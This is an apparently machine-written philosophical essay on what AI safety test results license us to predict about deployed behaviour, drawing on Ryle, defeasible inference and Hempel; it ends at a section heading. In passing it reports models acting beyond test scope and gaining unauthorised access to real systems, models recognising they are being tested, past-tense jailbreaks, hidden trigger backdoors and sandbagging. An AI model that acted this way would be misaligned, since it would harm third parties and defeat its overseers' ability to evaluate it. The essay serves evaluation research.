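# Whether safety evaluation results support certain or only probable predictions of deployed behaviour

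## Safety evaluations, deployment and kinds of inference

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can or does behave harmfully. Testers may ask a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, or put a coding agent into a simulated company and watch whether it deletes files it should leave alone. AI companies, outside evaluators and government institutes run such tests before a model's release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluations in general as systematic assessments of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts.

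Deployment is the use of a model outside tests, by real users or inside a company. Examples include a student asking a chatbot for help with an essay and an agent processing a firm's invoices overnight. Developers, evaluators and regulators care about test results mostly because they use them to predict what will happen in deployment. The inference from test results to deployment might be a deduction, an expectation that holds unless something interferes, or a forecast with a probability attached. The kind of inference affects how confident anyone should be in the prediction and what should change their mind about it.

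### What a test result records

In a hypothetical safety evaluation, a developer writes down what counts as misbehaviour, then holds 3,000 test conversations that each give a new model an opportunity to misbehave. A grader checks every transcript against the written standard and finds no failures.

Taken literally, this result describes only a past test. One version of the model, with particular instructions and settings, received these 3,000 sets of inputs, and one grader applying one standard counted no failures. Changing any of these conditions can change the number. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns against treating a harm rate as a property of the model alone, because the observed rate also depends on how the testers tried to elicit harm, scored the answers and sampled, and on what kind of attacker they had in mind. A stricter grader who counts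 borderline answers will find more failures in the same transcripts.

How testers access the model also matters. Many tests use the programming interface intended for software developers, while the public uses an app with web search and other features. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), an audit of this difference, reports that tests that rely on the programming interface and measure only accuracy miss much of what users get from the deployed product, including how consistently it answers, which sources it draws on and whether its safety mechanisms work.

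Generalising from a test to similar questions is uncertain even before deployment is considered. *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a test from its accuracy across the larger population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because the test questions are only a selection from that population, and two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the population. In the invented case, 0 in 3,000 is an exact count for the conversations that took place but an estimate for similar conversations the developer could have written.

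A claim about deployment requires a further inference, because users do not pick their requests from the developer's pool. Chan observes in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* that a released model meets a much wider range of circumstances than evaluators can stage, and gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, where users got around the safeguards shortly after release. Bengio and colleagues describe several cases of what they call an "evaluation gap". In one study, researchers gave language models extra training to make them sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Other researchers found that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense could get past a model's safety training.

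According to Kaur, inferring deployed behaviour from test results requires three things. The evaluators need enough tests to tell a real difference from chance, the test inputs have to represent what the model will meet in deployment, and a pass has to reflect some underlying safety property rather than just an ability to pass these particular tests. Meeting one requirement does little to meet the others. For example, if all 3,000 test conversations were in English and the users write in forty languages, another 3,000 in English would not make the tests much more representative.

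### Dispositions, capabilities and propensities

The underlying property in Kaur's last requirement is a disposition, a lasting property that consists in how a thing would act under certain conditions. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the philosophers' stock example of a wine glass. The glass is fragile even while it stands untouched in a cupboard, because it would break if something struck it hard enough. Unlike its shape, its fragility can't be seen just by looking at it. Honesty in an AI model is also a disposition. An honest model would tell the user if its program failed a check, and it is no less honest in a week when every program passes. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle held that statements about dispositions entitle us to infer some facts from others.

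Capabilities and propensities are both dispositions. A capability concerns what a person or system can do when the task demands it, and we can see it in how performance changes as the task gets harder. For example, a swimmer may manage a kilometre in a calm pool but only a hundred metres in a rough sea, and a model may multiply three-digit numbers reliably but begin to fail at eight digits.

A propensity is what someone or something tends to do when circumstances invite it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes this from a capability, which is what a subject can do. Voudouris and colleagues give the example of a model with a low propensity to disclose information about explosives, which is unlikely to explain how to build a bomb even in a context with strong incentives to do so.

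A model's propensities can keep it from doing what it is capable of. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) imagine a system that can assign staff to tasks in the most productive way but regularly doesn't, because of an age or gender bias. They add that more of a capability generally helps, whereas a propensity can do harm when it is either too strong or too weak. A model offered a certain 10 dollars, a 50% chance of 30 dollars or a 1% chance of 500 dollars does best on average by choosing the 50% chance, which is worth 15 dollars. A very cautious model takes the certain 10 dollars, and a reckless one takes the 1% chance, which is worth 5 dollars on average.

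A clean test result may not show which kind of disposition produced it. If the developer's 3,000 conversations all try to extract instructions for a bomb, a model that doesn't know how to build one will pass, and so will a model that knows but refuses. In deployment, the first model might give instructions if it has access to a search engine, and the second might do so if a user tells it a good enough story. Voudouris and colleagues therefore treat test behaviour as only a manifestation of a disposition in a narrow range of contexts, and they hold that measuring the disposition takes more than counting such manifestations.

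### Deduction, induction and defeasible inference

A deduction is an inference whose conclusion must be true if its premises are true. For example, if a mail server blocks every message over 20 megabytes and a message is 25 megabytes, the server will block it.

Inductive inference uses observed cases to draw conclusions about unobserved ones. For example, the 8.15 train has been late on 40 of the last 50 weekdays, so it will probably be late tomorrow. The premise can be true and the train can still arrive on time. Inductive conclusions often include a probability, which in this case could be 80%.

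A defeasible inference is a reasonable inference that further information can overturn without showing any premise false. The textbook example is inferring that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes such arguments as "rationally compelling but not deductively valid". They are very common. Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, starts from perception: the fact that a wall looks grey justifies believing that it is grey, although perception is fallible. Information that overturns a defeasible inference is called a defeater. For example, if a wall looks red and the observer then learns that all the light in the room is red, the belief that the wall is red loses its support, even though the wall does look red.

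Induction is also defeasible in a broad sense, but writers use the word "defeasible" differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves it for inferences from what normally happens and excludes scientific induction, though it grants that the division is to some extent artificial. One of its examples suggests a possible reason for the division, which is that what is normal is usually, but not always, what happens most often. "Birds fly" could be true even if a freak accident had left every surviving bird flightless, because flying would still be normal for a bird even though a count of living birds would find none that flew.

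The formal difference between deduction and the other two concerns what happens when someone adds a premise. Write $\Gamma$ for a set of premises, $C$ for a conclusion and $D$ for any additional premise. For deduction,

$$\text{if } \Gamma \vdash C, \text{ then } \Gamma, D \vdash C.$$

Logicians call this property monotonicity. It holds because $C$ is true in every situation where $\Gamma$ is true, including those where $D$ is also true. So the argument about the mail server is unaffected if the message is urgent or the chief executive wrote it. If the server lets the chief executive's messages through, then the premise that it blocks every message over 20 megabytes was false.

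Defeasible inference is non-monotonic, which means that new information may force us to withdraw a conclusion "even though none of the original premises is retracted" (encyclopedia article *Non-monotonic inference*, 2005). For example, it is reasonable to infer that Tweety flies if we know only that Tweety is a bird, but not if we also know that Tweety is a penguin.

New information can also weaken an inductive inference without changing the evidence behind it. If a train was late on 40 of the last 50 weekdays, the probability that it will be late tomorrow may be 0.8 given that record alone. If we then learn that a faster timetable for goods traffic will clear the line from tomorrow, the probability may fall to 0.2, although the record is the same.

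### Three conclusions from 0 in 3,000

The developer with 3,000 clean conversations now has to tell a regulator what to expect in deployment. At least three conclusions are on offer:

- **Flat prediction:** the model will not misbehave.
- **Qualified expectation:** expect the model not to misbehave, other things being normal.
- **Probabilistic forecast:** the model's rate of misbehaviour is probably below some figure, say 1 in 1,000 conversations.

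The flat prediction allows no exceptions. To deduce it from the test result, the developer would need a further premise, such as that the model never does in deployment what it did not do in the tests. The qualified expectation is the conclusion of a defeasible inference and includes no probability. For the probabilistic forecast, the probability that 3,000 clean tests can justify depends on statistical assumptions about how the tests relate to later use.

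Asking whether evaluation results support deductive or only probabilistic conclusions about deployment leaves out the qualified expectation, which is an ordinary way to think about people and animals. Parents who let their child play with a placid old dog expect it not to bite. They haven't proved that it won't, and they probably have no bite rate in mind. If they hear that the dog has hurt its paw, they will call the child away, but they need not conclude that the dog was never placid.

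The conclusions also differ in what would refute them. Suppose the company releases the model, which holds a million conversations in its first month.

| Conclusion | One failure in an ordinary conversation | One failure after a broken tool sends the model corrupted data | 400 failures in ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prediction | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
| Qualified expectation | Under strain, since nothing unusual explains the failure | Stands, if corrupted data is not normal | Refuted, unless an abnormal cause turns up |
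| Probabilistic forecast (below 1 in 1,000) | Stands | Stands | Stands |

If the forecast is at most 1 failure in 1,000 conversations, a million conversations should produce no more than about 1,000 failures, so a count of 400 is consistent with it. A count of 1,200 would refute it, because chance alone would shift the total by only a few dozen if the failures are independent. The qualified expectation is harder to test, because refuting it depends on what counts as normal, and a developer who decides that only after a failure can excuse almost any failure.

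A prediction can also lose support before the model fails. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment. Suppose the developer learns that this model had recognised the 3,000 conversations as tests. The count of 0 in 3,000 is still correct, and the model has not yet misbehaved anywhere. But the qualified expectation and the forecast have both lost much of their support. The deduction of the flat prediction remains valid, but there is now good reason to doubt the premise linking tests to deployment.

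Companies rely on such claims when they decide whether to release models. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that helps providers comply with the AI Act. Under its Commitment 4, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, companies with the most advanced models decide whether to go on developing, marketing or using a model based on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. The surrounding rules, in the institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, require a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market and describe model evaluations as integral to the work.

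A regulator who reads "no misbehaviour in 3,000 tests" as a flat prediction may see little need for monitoring after release. A regulator who reads it as a qualified expectation needs a list of the conditions under which it no longer holds. If the developer meant that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the regulator should multiply that rate by the expected traffic. A million conversations a month could then include up to about 1,000 failures. That may be tolerable if the failures are rude replies, but clearly not if they are usable help with a weapon.

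## What Ryle thought a statement about character lets us predict

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) treated vanity as a disposition. On his account, to call a man vain is to say how he tends to behave, and other people can check that by watching him. He was arguing against a view he traced to Descartes, on which each person's mind is a private place whose events nobody else can observe. On that view, someone who calls a man vain is guessing at hidden events, such as pangs of vanity, that cause his boasting. Ryle replied that a vain man never feels vain. If vanity were a feeling, the vain man would be the first to notice how vain he was.

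A man can be vain while asleep, so "he is vain" does not describe what he is doing at the moment. Ryle therefore had to explain what kind of statement it is and what people may conclude from it, and he started from laws of nature.

### Laws as inference-tickets

A law of nature mentions no particular object, so people can apply it to any object that fits. Ryle calls the law an "inference-ticket" because, like a season ticket, it can be used as often as needed, and anyone who knows it may use it to go from one fact to another. In his view, a student who can recite a law but cannot use it to infer or explain anything has not learned it.

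His example is a law about pendulums. Suppose that a longer pendulum swings more slowly than a shorter one by an amount proportional to the extra length. Someone who knows this and finds one pendulum three inches longer than another can infer how much slower it will swing. This is rough physics, because the time of a swing actually depends on the square root of the length. For small swings,

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{L}{g}},$$

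where $T$ is the time of one full swing, $L$ is the length and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A 39-inch pendulum takes about 2.00 seconds and a 42-inch pendulum about 2.07 seconds. Ryle's point survives the correction, because the law and a measurement together still give an exact answer. The inference is a deduction. If the law is true of these pendulums and the lengths are right, the longer one cannot take 2.5 seconds. A clockmaker who times it at 2.5 seconds has to look for a mistake in the premises.

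### Statements about individuals

Ryle holds that statements such as "John Doe knows French" are inference-tickets, as laws are. They "license us to predict, retrodict, explain and modify" what a person or thing does. To retrodict is to infer something about the past. The statement about Doe is not a law, because it names somebody, but it is open like a law, since it covers any French telegram, newspaper or caller he may meet. A colleague who knows that Doe knows French can predict that he will understand tomorrow's telegram from Paris and retrodict that he followed last week's call from Lyon. The colleague can also explain why Doe laughed at a French cartoon, and get him to do something by leaving him a note in French.

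Ryle thought that people generally learn facts about individuals before they learn laws, whereas some philosophers had suggested that people deduce such statements from laws. For example, people find that particular creatures have feathers and lay eggs before they learn that feathered creatures in general lay eggs. Similarly, John Doe's colleagues can find out that he knows French without any science of French speakers.

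A ticket of this kind is conditional. Ryle separates two answers to the question of why a glass broke. The first, that a stone hit it, reports a cause. The second, that the glass was brittle, means roughly that if anything strikes or twists it sharply, it will fly into pieces rather than stretch or dissolve. Nobody can predict from brittleness alone that the glass will break at 10 p.m., because they also need to know that something like a stone will hit it then.

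The same goes for people. A polite man passes the salt because he is polite, but he passes it at a particular moment because he heard his neighbour ask for it. Someone who knows only that he is polite cannot say whether he will pass the salt tonight. Dispositions can also change or end, so a statement about one may support predictions only for a time. Ryle's examples include a man who smoked for a year and rubber that had begun to lose its elasticity the previous summer.

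Ryle denied that an inference ticket needs the backing of a hidden process. If someone insists that a wire conducts electricity only because of unobserved activity inside it, he answers that discovering this activity would be useful because it would entitle us to predict and explain what the wire does, and we are often entitled to do that already. Critics such as David Armstrong disagreed. Alvarez (2015), in *Ryle on Motives and Dispositions*, quotes Armstrong's claim that anything with a disposition must also have a non-dispositional property responsible for its behaviour. She doubts that talk of dispositions implies this, even if it turns out to be true of all dispositions.

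The dispute affects prediction most in conditions nobody has tested. Someone who knows only that a wire has conducted every current so far has little basis for predicting how it will behave at a new temperature, but a physicist who understands the structure of the metal may be able to work it out.

### Where the licence falls short of deduction

Ryle treats the French speaker differently from the pendulum. He first says that a sleeping man knows French if, whenever he is addressed in French or shown a French newspaper, he responds sensibly or translates correctly. He then calls this too precise. We would not take back the claim that the man knows French if he failed to respond when asleep, absent-minded, drunk or in a panic, or if he mistranslated a highly technical treatise. We expect only that he will ordinarily manage most ordinary tasks in French. Ryle grants that "knows French" is vague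 but thinks it no less useful for most purposes.

Suppose John Doe knows French and a caller addresses him in French. We can reasonably infer that he will reply sensibly. If we learn that he is drunk, the conclusion loses its support, although both premises are still true. The inference is defeasible, and his drunkenness is a defeater. Ryle gives examples of defeaters that any reader would accept at once and leaves people to recognise others, such as concussion or a bad telephone line.

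The vain man is a less tidy case. Ryle unpacks vanity by saying that whenever situations of certain sorts have arisen, the man has "always or usually" tried to make himself prominent. The choice of adverb decides what kind of inference the ticket allows:

- **Always:** he always shows off when he has an audience, and he has an audience tonight, so he will show off tonight. This is a deduction.
- **Usually:** he usually shows off when he has an audience, and he has an audience tonight. Both premises can be true although he says nothing about himself all evening, because tonight may be an exception.

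Ryle is not consistent about whether a statement about character supports certain or only probable predictions. To explain what it means to say that a man boasted from vanity, he offers the law-like statement that whenever the man finds a chance of winning admiration and envy, he does whatever he thinks will produce them. There is no "usually" in it, so one missed chance to boast would refute it. It seems best to add "usually", because Ryle recognises that a person's motives compete. He describes a man who is very avaricious and rather fond of gardening. If a small financial loss would greatly improve his garden, he is likely to give up the orchids and keep the cash. A friend who knew only about the gardening would predict the opposite. Ryle says that even a motive as strong as a miser's prevails "always, or nearly always".

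A statement about character also leaves open which action to expect. We expect roughly one sort of action from a cigarette-smoker but many from a greedy man. A vain man may talk about himself, seek out eminent people, reject criticism or slip away when the conversation turns to someone else's merits. His hosts can be confident that he will do something vain at dinner without knowing what it will be.

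The contrast between "infer" and "deduce" is an interpretation of Ryle's examples. He does not draw it himself in discussing them, and he uses "infer" of the pendulum too. Others read him similarly. In her introduction to the 2009 edition, Julia Tanney denies that Ryle is committed to logical entailments between descriptions of someone's mind and descriptions of behaviour. She says that such ascriptions are "defeasible in an open-ended set of circumstances". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* describes his inference-tickets as "pro tanto and occasion-sensitive". A pro tanto warrant supports a conclusion that other considerations can outweigh, and an occasion-sensitive one supports different expectations on different occasions.

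The way people acquire these tickets adds further uncertainty. Ryle imagines a man who gives up a well-paid post for a humble government job. His motive may be patriotism, or he may want to avoid military service. We can ask him, but he may not be frank, even with himself. So we look at whether his words, actions and embarrassments on this and other occasions fit a timid man who dislikes discipline, or a man who cares little for money and would sacrifice anything to help win the war. Ryle calls this settling the man's character by induction. The observer can therefore misjudge the man's character, and even an observer who judges it correctly can be wrong about what he will do on a particular day.

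### "Can" and "tends to"

Ryle explains words such as "can" and "must" by the inferences they allow or forbid. Saying that something can happen means only that we may not rule it out. His example is that stones can float, because pumice does. Someone who knows only that an object is a stone therefore may not conclude either that it will sink or that it will float.

"Tends to" is stronger. If something tends to happen, it is "a good bet" that it will. Ryle's example is a dog called Fido, who tends to howl when the moon shines. The table extends the example to the other words.

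| What Fido's owner tells a guest | What the guest may infer on a moonlit night |
|---|---|
| He cannot howl | He will not howl |
| He can howl | It is not safe to count on silence |
| He tends to howl | Howling is to be expected, unless something prevents it |
| He must howl | He will howl |

The "unless" in the third row is Ryle's own. Fido barks at the moon unless his master is gruff with him.

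"Can" also has a more demanding use. A child who can tie a reef-knot ties one nearly every time when one is needed and the child is trying. In this sense, Ryle says, a person who can do something will succeed reasonably often without the help of luck. The ambiguity matters for claims about AI capabilities. An evaluator who says that a model can write working malware may mean that it did so once in 500 attempts, which is enough to stop anyone ruling it out, or that it does so reliably on request. These findings would justify quite different precautions.

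Ryle does not say how probable an event must be to count as "a good bet". If he means more likely than not, the standard is too high for many tendencies. A horse that is prone to kick may kick only one visitor in fifty. Nobody should bet that it will kick the next visitor, but its owner should still put up a warning. An AI model's harmful tendencies can matter at much lower rates, because the model holds so many conversations. Ryle's account helps people decide what to expect of someone on a given occasion, but it offers no way to estimate how often exceptions will occur.

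### Boasting once

In 1957 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe objected to Ryle's account of motives. If "he boasted from vanity" means that the boast fits a general pattern in the man's conduct, then nobody can boast from vanity just once. But people do, as when a modest man shows off one evening in front of an old rival.

Alvarez reports that B. T. Wilkins defended Ryle against Anscombe's objection in 1963. Wilkins thought the objection assumed that a vain man must act vainly always or very often. He argued that Ryle was not committed to this, because a law-like statement about what someone does in certain situations implies nothing about how often he does it. Alvarez answers that Wilkins does not address Anscombe's objection, which is that a man who is not vain at all may boast from vanity once, though Ryle's analysis seems to make that impossible.

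Alvarez has the stronger argument, but Wilkins's observation still matters for prediction. Suppose a vain man boasts at nine out of ten opportunities. He will boast about nine times in a week with ten dinner parties and not at all in a week spent walking alone, though he is equally vain in both. To predict how often he will boast, we need to know his schedule as well as his character.

Alvarez's remedy is to separate motives from character traits. Suppose John joins a tennis club. If we say his motive was ambition, we mean that he wanted to get ahead and thought joining would help. If we say he joined because he is very ambitious, we add that ambition tends to move him, and only this addition helps us predict what he will do next month. Similarly, an evaluator who establishes that a model falsified a result in order to finish a task has explained one action, but needs more cases to establish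 whether the model tends to do such things. Alvarez also points out that people sometimes act out of character, so knowing that someone has a trait does not establish why they acted on a particular occasion.

### Traits and past conduct

Ryle compared statements about character to laws, which cover new cases as well as old ones. On that view, calling someone generous does more than sum up what the person has done so far, as a batting average does for a cricketer. If it were only a summary, as a sceptic might say, a prediction would need the extra assumption that the person will carry on in the same way. However, Ryle's comparison with glass makes a person's record look less important than it is. A shopkeeper can tell that an unused glass is fragile from what it is made of, but nobody can tell that a stranger is generous in that way.

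Alvarez explains the difference by arguing that regular conduct, or at least a regular inclination to it, is part of what a character trait is, not just evidence for it. Someone whom generosity has never moved is not generous. She allows that a man whom others always keep away from food is still greedy, provided he regularly feels the urge to overeat. But someone who regularly feels the urge to run from danger and regularly masters it is not a coward. She adds that a trait makes some conduct easier, so a mean person finds it easier to be mean than to be generous. Because of this, a trait bears on future conduct in a way that a batting average does not.

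On this view, a statement about character is based on past behaviour but is also about future behaviour. A developer is more like the generous person's friends than the shopkeeper, because nobody can yet establish that a new model is honest from its design alone, so its behaviour in tests has to serve as its record. Alvarez's distinction between outside restraint and self-restraint also applies when a separate filter blocks a model's harmful answers. A clean record then describes the model and the filter together. The model may still be disposed to give those answers, in which case it will give them when someone runs it without the filter.

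### Beliefs and wants together

What someone does on a given occasion depends on all of their beliefs and wants together, so it is doubtful that we can predict it from any one of them. Stout's *What you know when you know how someone behaves* quotes a version of this objection that Gilbert Harman published in 1973. Neither believing it will rain nor wanting to stay dry is enough on its own to make a man take an umbrella, so no particular way of behaving goes with the belief alone.

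Alston (1971), in *Dispositions and Occurrences*, describes a man who believes his boss is coming to dinner. If the man wants to please his boss, and knows that the boss likes Scotch and that there is none in the house, he will buy some. A neighbour who knows only about the dinner cannot predict that he will buy Scotch.

The difficulty also applies to Ryle's own example of the man who knows French. Stout points out that the man might be a French spy with a reason to hide his French, in which case he will do very badly at most tasks that involve it. This case is harder to set aside than drunkenness or panic, because the spy's French is unimpaired and he is using his wits to conceal it.

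Harman aimed his argument at behaviourism, the theory that we can define mental states by behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ryle held no such theory. Stout instead agrees that conduct depends on a person's whole state of mind, and argues that Ryle can agree too. On his account, an observer first learns how someone behaves overall, without dividing this into separate beliefs and wants. For example, the observer may know that when this person goes out, she takes her umbrella if it is going to rain and leaves it otherwise. The observer then knows how she acts on the assumption of rain and, on seeing her act that way, can say that she believes it will rain before working out what else she believes or wants. The observer can go on to identify further beliefs one at a time, but never all of them.

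This is a good answer to the charge that Ryle must ignore how beliefs and wants combine. It also shows how little a stranger can predict from a single fact about someone. The observer can predict that the woman will take an umbrella from knowing many of her habits, not just her belief that it will rain.

A test of one disposition in a model has the same weakness. A model's honest answers when nothing depends on them are limited evidence of how it will answer when it has instructions to close as many sales as possible. A model with some reason to hide a skill could, like the spy, fail the tasks that evaluators designed to reveal it.

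### Judging people and judging models

Ryle begins his book with people who have to judge character in ordinary life, such as teachers, magistrates, employers, parents and enemies. He says they know well enough how to settle their daily questions about the people they deal with, and how to correct their mistakes. They also try to change people through criticism, teaching, punishment or bribery, and adjust their methods when they see the results.

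An evaluator can use "This model is honest" as an inference-ticket in Ryle's sense, with conditions attached, without understanding everything that goes on inside the model. The evaluator can also treat the model's account of its own motives with the caution that Ryle recommends for the man who took the government job. Dishonesty takes many forms, so the tests should be varied rather than limited to one type of lie.

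The comparison with parents carries over less easily to the range of situations observed. Parents have seen their child tired, ill, bored, frightened and showing off to friends, over many years. The developer with 3,000 clean conversations may have recorded more episodes than any parent could remember, but they all come from a pool that one team designed, perhaps over a few weeks.

Ryle's judges also know what counts as an excuse. People learn from a lifetime among other people that drink and panic can spoil someone's French. They have much less shared experience of models, and few would have guessed that putting a harmful request in the past tense could get it past a model's safety training. When a model fails, evaluators may therefore be unsure whether to blame unusual circumstances or withdraw the claim about its character.

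A person's character usually changes slowly enough for friends to notice. A company can retrain a model or rewrite its instructions overnight without renaming the model, so last month's tests may have been run on a system that nobody uses any more.

Finally, an employer who trusts a clerk because the clerk is usually careful risks only one clerk's mistakes, and can check the work. A company that trusts a model because it usually behaves well may be relying on that tendency in a million conversations a month, most of which no one will read.

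## When a conclusion about deployed behaviour can be deduced

A developer who wants to deduce a conclusion about deployment needs premises with no "usually" in them. Let X be some kind of misbehaviour, such as giving usable instructions for a weapon, and let C be a kind of situation, such as a text conversation in English with no outside tools. The argument is then:

- **Behaviour premise:** in every situation of kind C, this model does not do X.
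- **Coverage premise:** deployment contains only situations of kind C.
- **Conclusion:** in deployment, this model will not do X.

In symbols, with $D(s)$ for "$s$ is a situation in deployment",

$$\forall s\,(C(s)\rightarrow\neg X(s)),\;\; \forall s\,(D(s)\rightarrow C(s))\;\vdash\;\forall s\,(D(s)\rightarrow\neg X(s)).$$

The argument is valid, so the only thing left to dispute is whether a developer can establish the premises.

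### Why tests entail neither premise

The developer's 3,000 clean conversations show that the model did not do X in those conversations, but C contains many more. For a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about $10^{470}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens.

Suppose a second model gives exactly the same answers in the 3,000 conversations, but does X whenever a prompt contains a certain nine-word phrase that no tester typed. The behaviour premise is false of this model even though its test record is the same, so the record cannot entail the premise. Such a model could be built in practice. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that someone could use cryptography to plant a trigger that would be very hard to detect for anyone who did not know it.

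Test results do entail the behaviour premise if the tests cover all of C and the system always gives the same output for the same input. For example, a loan-screening program that takes twenty yes-or-no answers has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a computer can try them all.

The coverage premise is about deployment, which test results do not describe, so it needs another source, such as the product's design. For example, a railway company could limit passengers to 200 fixed questions, all of which could be tested. Most chatbots have no such limit because users can type whatever they like and attach files.

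Making one premise easier to establish tends to make the other harder. If C means "the conversations we tested", the behaviour premise has good support, but the coverage premise is false as soon as a user writes something new. Widening C to "any conversation at all" makes the coverage premise true, but the tests then provide far too little evidence to establish the behaviour premise.

### "Other things being equal"

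A developer might weaken the behaviour premise to "other things being equal, this model does not do X". If the developer lists the other things, the list will probably leave something out, and then the premise is false. For example, the list might rule out broken tools and obvious trickery but miss that the model does X when asked politely in the past tense. If the developer does not list them, the premise comes close to "the model does not do X unless something makes it do X", which is true even of a model that does X every day.

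The philosopher Carl Hempel found a similar problem in physics. He had earlier helped develop the covering-law model of explanation, first with Paul Oppenheim in 1948. On this model, scientists explain an event by deducing it from general laws and a description of the circumstances, and they can predict events the same way. Ryle's prediction about the longer pendulum has this form. In *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, Hempel (1962) contrasted this deductive mode with an inductive one, in which the laws are statistical and only make the event likely.

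Hempel (1988), in *Provisoes*, argued that scientific theories do not, in general, support strict deductions from one observable fact to another. In his example, someone breaks a bar magnet in two and hangs the halves close together on long threads. The theory of magnetism leads us to expect that they will swing into a straight line, but a strong magnetic field nearby would turn them another way, and a draught might too. The theory does not guarantee that these are absent, so the prediction also needs the assumption, usually unstated, that nothing else is affecting the magnets. Hempel called such an assumption a proviso.

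He thought it unhelpful to call provisos "other things being equal" clauses. "What other things, and equal to what?" he asked. A proviso is the claim that the description of a particular case includes every factor that affects the outcome. Investigators may miss a factor even when they have used all the evidence available to them. They also cannot attach a single proviso to the theory permanently, because each new application needs its own.

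In some cybersecurity evaluations, models from Anthropic's Claude family were told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet, and that in four incidents Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The inference that an attack in these tests could reach only simulated targets depended on the false assumption that Claude had no connection to anything else.

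When a prediction fails, the theory may still be right, because a proviso may not have held. Hempel gives the example of Uranus, which did not move as Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers guessed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and they found Neptune. Hempel also discusses Robert Millikan's claim that electric charge comes in multiples of a smallest unit. Felix Ehrenhaft reported smaller charges, and Millikan suggested that dust, evaporation or a failing battery had spoiled the measurements. Other work supported Millikan, but nobody ever fully established what had spoiled them. Hempel warns that a general policy of blaming unspecified provisos would leave a theory with no power to predict anything.

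A developer who blames a model's failure on unusual circumstances should name the circumstance and show that the failure occurs when it is present and stops when it is removed. The developer can often test this by running the same conversation with and without the suspected cause.

### What does follow from a result

In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, the model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations.

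If the institute read the transcripts correctly, it follows that Mythos 5 can act in this way and that the claim that it never does is false, however many further runs are clean. It does not follow that the released product can do the same, because the testers had deliberately enabled internet access and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases.

| Result | What follows | What does not follow |
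|---|---|---|
| No failures in 3,000 conversations | The model did not fail in those conversations | It will not fail in the next one |
| 9 failures in 43 runs | The model can fail under those conditions, and does not always do so | It will fail in about 21% of similar tasks in deployment |
| One success at a difficult task | The model can do that task | It can do it reliably |
| No success in 500 attempts at a task | Those attempts failed | The model cannot do the task |

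Searches for past failures have the same asymmetry. Anthropic found the first three of its four incidents by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. This proved that there had been at least three incidents but did not rule out more. The scan had missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident was found there in August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. This is far better evidence that there are no more, though it still depends on how reliably the search method detects incidents.

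### The argument from inability

If a model cannot do X, it will not do X. This deduction is valid, and it is convenient because it holds regardless of the model's propensities. For example, a model that cannot write working malware will not write any, even if it tries whenever a user asks.

But testers infer the inability by induction. They see the model fail a set of tasks and conclude that it would also fail with better prompting, other tools or more attempts. The non-profit evaluator METR tried something similar before the release of Mythos 5, running the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks in the hope of finding a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR concluded that these tasks could not supply an upper bound.

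METR still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and, in an open-ended research task, focus on the wrong measures of success. The results also fitted the general trend in capabilities, and Anthropic had supplied a little more evidence. These are reasonable grounds for calling the conclusion "likely", as METR did, but not for calling it certain.

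Such judgements are becoming harder to make. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Evaluators learn about a model's limits mainly from the tasks it fails, and strong models fail few tasks.

METR's October 2026 review of a risk assessment by Anthropic relied heavily on the argument from inability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers, among other things, misalignment, meaning aims or tendencies in a model that its developers did not intend. Anthropic grades its claims in words, saying for example that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and that severe misalignment that is pervasive and unknown to the company is "very unlikely". It also lists ways it could be wrong, including that capabilities and propensities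 might change suddenly as models get larger.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough, rather than that safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

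These judgements are consistent. A weak model may cause no catastrophe whether its tendencies are good or bad, so someone can be fairly confident of the outcome without knowing which it has. That confidence does not carry over to a stronger model, and it may not last long. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

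### Models as fixed programs

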